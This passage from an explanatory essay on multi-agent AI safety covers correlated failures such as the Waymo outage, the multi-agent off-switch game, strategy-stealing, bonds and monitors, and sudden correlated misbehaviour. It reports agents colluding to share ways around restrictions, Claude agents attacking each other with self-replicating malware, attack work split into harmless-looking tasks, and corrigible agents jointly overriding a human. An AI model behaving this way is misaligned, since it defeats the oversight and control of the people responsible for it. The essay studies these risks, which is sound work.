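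This is weak evidence that more capable models are less safe. The study had only 43 runs across several setups, with three or four agents in each, and Mori and Johnson did not test whether the difference between large and small models was statistically significant. The personality instructions and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs, so model size may not have caused the difference.

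The agents' goal also differed from the one behind the coin toss. They scored a point for requesting the resource when there was room or staying out when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. If four independent agents all requested with the same probability, set so that none could score more by changing its own, each would request about 65 percent of the time. Together they would overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. The small models overloaded it slightly less often than that, so correlation isn't needed to explain their result.

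The large models did worse, but at least partly because they requested too much. They overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, so they must have averaged at least 2.2 requests per round, more than the resource could serve even if they had taken turns perfectly.

In other runs, Mori and Johnson gave three agents the same personality and a resource that could serve only one. Optimists overloaded it in 89 percent of rounds and trend-followers in 81 percent. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25.0 percent, close to the 25.9 percent expected if each agent requested at random one third of the time. The agents' requests showed little correlation in any of these groups. The optimists failed because each of them requested nearly every time, so the overload rate depended on which habit the agents shared.

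### Petrol stations that match each other's prices

Similar agents can also harm people outside the group while serving their owners well. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two or three competing stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), writing under the same title, put the increase at almost 40 percent compared with areas where no station had adopted it.

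If p is the share of local stations without the software, customers were no worse off until p reached zero. A likely reason is that a price cut pays only while rivals are slow to respond. A station with the software can still win customers by undercutting one without it, but when both have it, each can match the other's cut at once, so neither gains by cutting. Clark and Ershov report that where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

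The economists could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in at least two of four measures, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. To separate the software's effect from other local causes, they relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it. They also did not know whether rivals used the same product, so the result is good evidence that harm can depend on every local competitor using an algorithm, but not that the algorithms have to be identical.

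### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer blocked traffic.

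In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them because of dark traffic lights. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

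SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a city hearing on the failure in March 2026. Workers had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The summary lists over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

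Asking for help when unsure is a sensible rule for a single car, and Waymo notes that it had worked in smaller outages. The trouble arose because many cars needed the same helpers at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each need one minute of help and there are 20 helpers. If the requests arrive spread over an hour, the helpers can keep up. If they all arrive together, the last car waits 40 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo would not disclose how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the service could handle.

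The legal scholar Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis also blocked others, and that such a jam is hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire. A low crash rate per mile, such as Waymo's, is weak evidence about this risk because it averages over mostly ordinary days.

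### When similarity helps

A shared design also made the failure easier to repair. Within days, Waymo began giving its whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars would need to ask for confirmation less often. If the cars had come from twenty companies, fewer might have been stuck for the same reason, but the city would have had to wait for twenty repairs. But updating every car at once doesn't prevent the first failure, and a faulty update would reach them all just as quickly.

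Identical agents can also coordinate in ways that strangers can't. In Mori and Johnson's game, four copies of one program could have avoided every overload and used the full capacity in every round by taking turns, with agents 1 and 2 requesting in odd rounds and agents 3 and 4 in even rounds. Copies need only a number or some other way to tell themselves apart. If an agent that always made a request replaced one of the four, the schedule would fail in half of all rounds, the same rate as if the other three had tossed coins.

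Whether similarity is good can depend on whose interests count. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent random rankings, only 0.3 percent would have got none. But Kim and colleagues also cite an argument by Peng and Garg that a shared ranking can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people are hired either way and those who get offers have more of them to choose from.

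Similarity therefore helps when agents succeed by doing the same thing, such as keeping to one side of the road, or by following a common plan. It hurts when they need to do different things but receive the same information and have no way to divide the work, as when they compete for a limited resource such as a few remote helpers. It also hurts when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. A fleet may need both similarity and difference, for example by having all its cars follow the same right-of-way rules while a separately designed system checks their decisions.

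## Will a well-behaved majority keep the rest in check?

A few dangerous agents might matter little if most agents are safe, because the safe ones could catch them and limit the damage. Human societies work roughly this way. They contain thieves and fraudsters, but enough people are honest, and the police are strong enough, for daily life to go on. Applied to AI agents, the argument needs six premises:

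1. Most agents are well behaved.
2. Well-behaved agents together make a well-behaved group.
3. They notice when another agent misbehaves.
4. They have the means and the authority to stop it.
5. Defence costs no more than attack.
6. The majority does not turn bad all at once.

Any of these can fail while the other five hold, so a high share of well-behaved agents, p, doesn't settle the question by itself.

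### What counts as a majority

Premise 1 has some experimental support. For example, two current Claude models never cheated in Ozer and colleagues' teams, so developers can evidently train agents that resist a bad example. It is less clear whether such agents will dominate the market, because their safety checks use computing power and time. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

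Counting agents can also mislead. One owner could register a thousand copies of an agent and outnumber everyone else, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. And if 1 percent of agents control 40 percent of the computing power, the other 99 percent can easily outvote them but may struggle to stop them in a conflict.

### Good agents that make a bad group

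An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that corrigible agents can stop being corrigible when they interact.

In their model, an agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The human knows whether the action is worthwhile but sometimes chooses badly. Let μ be the benefit the agent expects from acting, σ its uncertainty about that benefit, and β a measure of how erratic the human is. If the agent's beliefs about the benefit are normally distributed, it prefers to wait when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, for example, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The agent acts without asking if μ is above the range and switches itself off if μ is below it.

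Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's −0.48. If both run, they share a budget, and the result is 40 percent of the first campaign's value plus 60 percent of the second's. The table shows what agent 1 expects from each choice.

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
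|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap its campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Without the other campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. Otherwise it prefers to launch, because a manager free to choose might run only the other campaign. Agent 2's best response is to launch as well, so both override the manager. This is the only stable outcome, even though each agent would have waited on its own.

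The example is very close to the limit of 0.5, but the problem also occurs further below it. If each agent values its own campaign at m and the other's at −m, the formula implies that launching is stable for both whenever m is above 0.3. Agents with m between 0.3 and 0.5 would therefore pass a corrigibility test when tested individually but could fail it when tested together.

The best support for premise 2 comes from the same paper. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together, however many there are, if the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values. They call this result fragile. If running both campaigns is worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will stop waiting. An agent that expects only 0.1 would still wait, so agents well inside the limit can tolerate some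 interaction.

An earlier version of the paper has an example in which the behaviour of others matters more directly. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can act at once or wait for its government. Each scores 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it scores 4 and the other scores 2. If the other system waits with probability p, waiting scores 6p + 2(1 − p) on average and acting scores 4p + 3(1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above one third.

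The requirement becomes much stricter with more rivals. Suppose a system faces ten others, and the lower payoffs follow if even one of them acts. The chance that all ten wait must then exceed one third, so each must wait with a probability of about 90 percent. A bare majority of patient systems would not be enough. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the systems choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Communication might help them agree to wait, but it would also let them deceive each other.

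### Noticing misconduct

Agents that work together can see far more of each other's behaviour than human supervisors can, and some object to what they see. In the DeepMind swarm, 24 of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating refused to join in and raised the alarm. If each witness independently had the same chance of objecting, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of three witnesses would object.

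But witnesses are not always a random sample of agents. The hidden message board behind the attack on Hugging Face seems to have drawn mainly agents that were already looking for ways to cheat. In August 2026, Anderson knew of no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the others. Clark describes a similar case from June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents, which were allowed to read the internet but not write on it, used the wiki to ask each other for answers and share ways around their restrictions.

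Sometimes no single agent sees anything wrong. Anderson describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. Even if each of those agents had been willing to report a crime, it could have seen nothing to report.

Tomašev and colleagues would look for such patterns by searching records of transactions between agents for signs like circular payments or coordinated prices. They expect capable agents to stay just below any fixed limit, so they would keep the exact triggers secret from everyone in the market. But a separate monitor would then be responsible for noticing misconduct, and its success depends less on how many agents are well behaved.

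### The means and authority to stop it

Tomašev and colleagues make the most detailed case for having many agents keep each other in check. They think general-purpose AI may first appear as a network of specialised agents that trade with one another. They argue that such a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because regulators can see and control transactions more easily than they can see inside a model. Their proposal includes reputation scores, automatic limits that slow or halt trading when activity surges, and bonds that an agent must deposit before taking on a high-stakes task.

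A bond can deter cheating even when most cheating goes undetected. Suppose an agent that cheats gains $1,000 unless it is caught, and the chance of being caught is 20 percent. Its expected gain is $800, so a bond above $4,000, forfeited if it is caught, makes cheating unprofitable. This works only if the agent or its owner cares about the money and someone can reliably judge what happened. The proposal gives that job to an independent AI overseer, which attackers may also try to manipulate.

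Without such institutions, well-behaved agents can do little. DeepMind's whistleblowers sent complaints to a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring, according to Clark. The researchers concluded that such groups need graduated penalties and a way to settle disputes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) calls for agent identities, incident reporting and automated containment that acts as fast as the agents do.

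It is also unclear what a defensive AI could legally do. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares such an AI with existing organisations. A private security firm can protect its clients' computers but has few rights beyond them. The police can act only within their own territory and only after someone has broken the law. An army can act abroad, but doing so may start a war. An attacker can ignore these limits, steal money and break into other people's servers. But the defender has some advantages, such as public credibility, lawful funding and help from the authorities.

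Giving agents more power over each other is also risky. When Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting goals in a shared codebase, the agents tried to shut one another down and, in Anderson's account, escalated to self-replicating malware. They didn't need to be malicious to do this, since each was pursuing its assigned goal. An agent that can stop others therefore needs a way to tell misconduct from disagreement. Central enforcement avoids some of these fights, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people or the agents themselves might take control of it.

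### Whether defence can match attack

Suppose safe agents control 99 percent of the world's resources and a dangerous agent controls the other 1 percent. The safe agents could form 99 groups, each with the same resources as the dangerous agent, and each group could copy whatever that agent did to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the dangerous agent, so the safe groups together would hold about 99 percent of all influence.

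The alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined what this argument requires in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI does to shape the distant future, people with similar resources can do something comparable and gain about as much flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use.

Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. An AI or institution that pursues something easy to check, such as profit, may be easier to build than one that pursues what people really want. Agents with simple goals may find it easier to coordinate. People have to survive with their judgement intact to decide later how to use their influence, while an AI with a fixed goal may not need them. Some values are easier to argue for than others. An agent that cares little about the world can threaten to destroy what others value.

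In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, and so lose ground to an AI that doesn't. People also can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that a user could make a request as general as gaining resources and keeping the user in control of them, and let the AI work out which resources would be useful. He also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

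Copying also fails when a strategy endangers everyone, even if every group is able to use it. Suppose each of 100 groups can double its resources with an experiment that has a 1 percent chance of destroying the world. If only one dangerous group runs it, the risk is 1 percent. If the other 99 copy it to keep up, the risk rises to 63 percent.

For some attacks, copying the attacker's methods wouldn't help the majority. Imagine 1,000 agents with equal resources, of which 10 are dangerous. Each of the 10 tries once a month to release an engineered virus that would kill a large part of humanity, and the other 990 have a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt. With 120 attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70 percent. The 990 couldn't undo the deaths, and releasing a virus of their own would only kill more people. To keep the risk down to 1 percent a year, they could let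 through no more than about one attempt in 12,000.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that if an attacker can take over by winning in a single field, strong defences in every other field don't help. It rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present, but calls its ratings speculative. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is also pessimistic about whether good general-purpose AIs could stop bad ones, partly because people may not trust the good ones enough to let them act. One extreme remedy Byrnes considers is using friendly AIs that are not corrigible, which would give up one kind of safety to gain another.

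Defenders can improve these odds by making attacks harder to start. In the virus example, if companies that make DNA refused enough suspicious orders to prevent 95 percent of the attempts, only six would remain each year, and the risk would fall from 70 to about 6 percent. Defenders don't need to identify the dangerous agents first for this to work.

### Harms set by the average agent and by the worst one

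A majority can contain some harms much better than others. The table keeps the share of dangerous agents at 1 percent and uses the attempt and success rates from the virus example, but without the screening. The last column replaces the virus with an ordinary theft, in which the victims lose one agent's yearly output each time it succeeds.

| Agents in total | Dangerous agents | Chance of at least one success a year | Average yearly loss from theft |
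|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 11% | 0.12% of output |
| 1,000 | 10 | 70% | 0.12% of output |
| 10,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.12% of output |

Losses from theft depend on how agents behave on average. They stay at the same small fraction of output as the population grows, and the other agents can compensate the victims. The same is roughly true of spam, minor fraud and useless entries in a shared database. Halving the number of bad agents roughly halves the harm, so raising p, the share of well-behaved agents, helps even if it never reaches 1. Fees also work well here, because reducing the harm is enough. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, suggest charging agents more for adding material that a shared database already contains.

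The risk from the virus depends on the worst agent, because one success is enough. It therefore grows with the number of dangerous agents, even if their share stays the same. The same is true of leaking a secret, which nobody can make everyone forget, and of stealing a powerful model, which the thief can then copy. A bond or an insurance policy is little use against such harms if the damage exceeds what the agent's owner could pay.

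Many other harms lie in between because they require several bad agents at once, such as enough to shift a convention or outvote the honest members of a committee. Defenders can also sometimes change which kind of harm they face. If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, the loss is permanent, but if the company has good backups, restoring them may take only an afternoon. Making a harm reversible can therefore improve safety more than raising p from 99 to 99.9 percent.

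### An enforcer in every place

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers an extreme case of the worst-agent problem, a future in which humanity has settled billions of galaxies, each with millions of inhabited star systems. One of those systems might create vast suffering or, if physics allows, trigger a process that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. If only one system in a trillion did either, there would still be about a thousand such systems. The well-behaved majority would be too far away to intervene, and punishment afterwards would be useless.

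Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" strong enough to overrule everyone in the new colony. It would enforce a short list of rules and stop any further probe from leaving without its own nightwatchman. Safety would then depend on whether the nightwatchmen worked, rather than on the share of well-behaved colonies.

Whether they should all share one design depends on how far the damage from a rogue colony can spread. Suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. A single design then carries a 1 percent chance that every colony is unprotected. With 100 designs, each guarding an equal number of colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed is 63 percent. The expected share of unprotected colonies is 1 percent in both cases. A single design is safer if one rogue colony can destroy all the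 others, but many designs are better if the damage stays local, because they make it very unlikely that every colony fails. Forethought recognises this trade-off but doesn't resolve it.

We can learn little from the proposal about how today's agents behave, and it depends on speculative technology. But it shows that even a share of well-behaved agents extremely close to 1 isn't enough when one failure can ruin everything and help can't arrive in time. It also replaces the problem of controlling many agents with the problem of trusting one kind of agent completely. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules.

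*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies a similar idea to Earth, where a single AI would prevent wars and large-scale bioterrorism. Some of its variants reintroduce mutual checking on a small scale. In one, a Chinese system oversees the United States and its allies, and an American system oversees the rest of the world. The paper doesn't explain who would decide if the two systems disagreed. All the variants in which a powerful AI enforces the peace also depend on developers having largely solved the problem of making that AI trustworthy.

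### When the majority turns at once

The majority can't police the minority if both start misbehaving at the same time. Anderson thinks developers underestimate the risk of such "sudden turns". Harmful ideas could spread from agent to agent, or many agents could encounter the same trigger, such as a passage in a company's shared code that makes every agent that reads it misbehave. Neither requires the agents to have been secretly plotting, so evidence that today's models have no consistent hidden goals doesn't rule out either.

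A high average share of well-behaved agents can hide the risk that all agents misbehave at once. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared trigger makes every agent misbehave, and that all of them behave well otherwise. The average share of well-behaved agents is 99.9 percent, but the chance of at least one day of universal misbehavior in 1,000 days is 63 percent if the days are independent. If each agent instead misbehaved independently at the same rate, about one in a thousand would be misbehaving on any given day, and the rest could respond.

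The evidence for sudden turns is still limited. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning stopped self-spreading ideas. Populations that run on several companies' models should also be less likely to fail all at once. Anderson notes that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals. The agents also tried only to get the answers to their test. Anderson expects later groups to be more ambitious, because agents with large goals have more reason to recruit others, but calls the evidence from this incident mixed.

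Correlated failure also threatens the safeguards around the agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation. They say the layers will be robust enough if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each layer independently misses 10 percent of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 1 percent of attacks exploit a weakness that all four share, at least one in 100 gets through.

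Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different family of models from the agents they watch. That should help, though models from different families still share many errors. Some of the limits in Tomašev and colleagues' market could be simpler, such as a fixed cap on how many transactions an agent can make in a minute. This would slow the damage even if every agent were misbehaving, provided none of them could switch it off, though it couldn't be used to identify harmful transactions.
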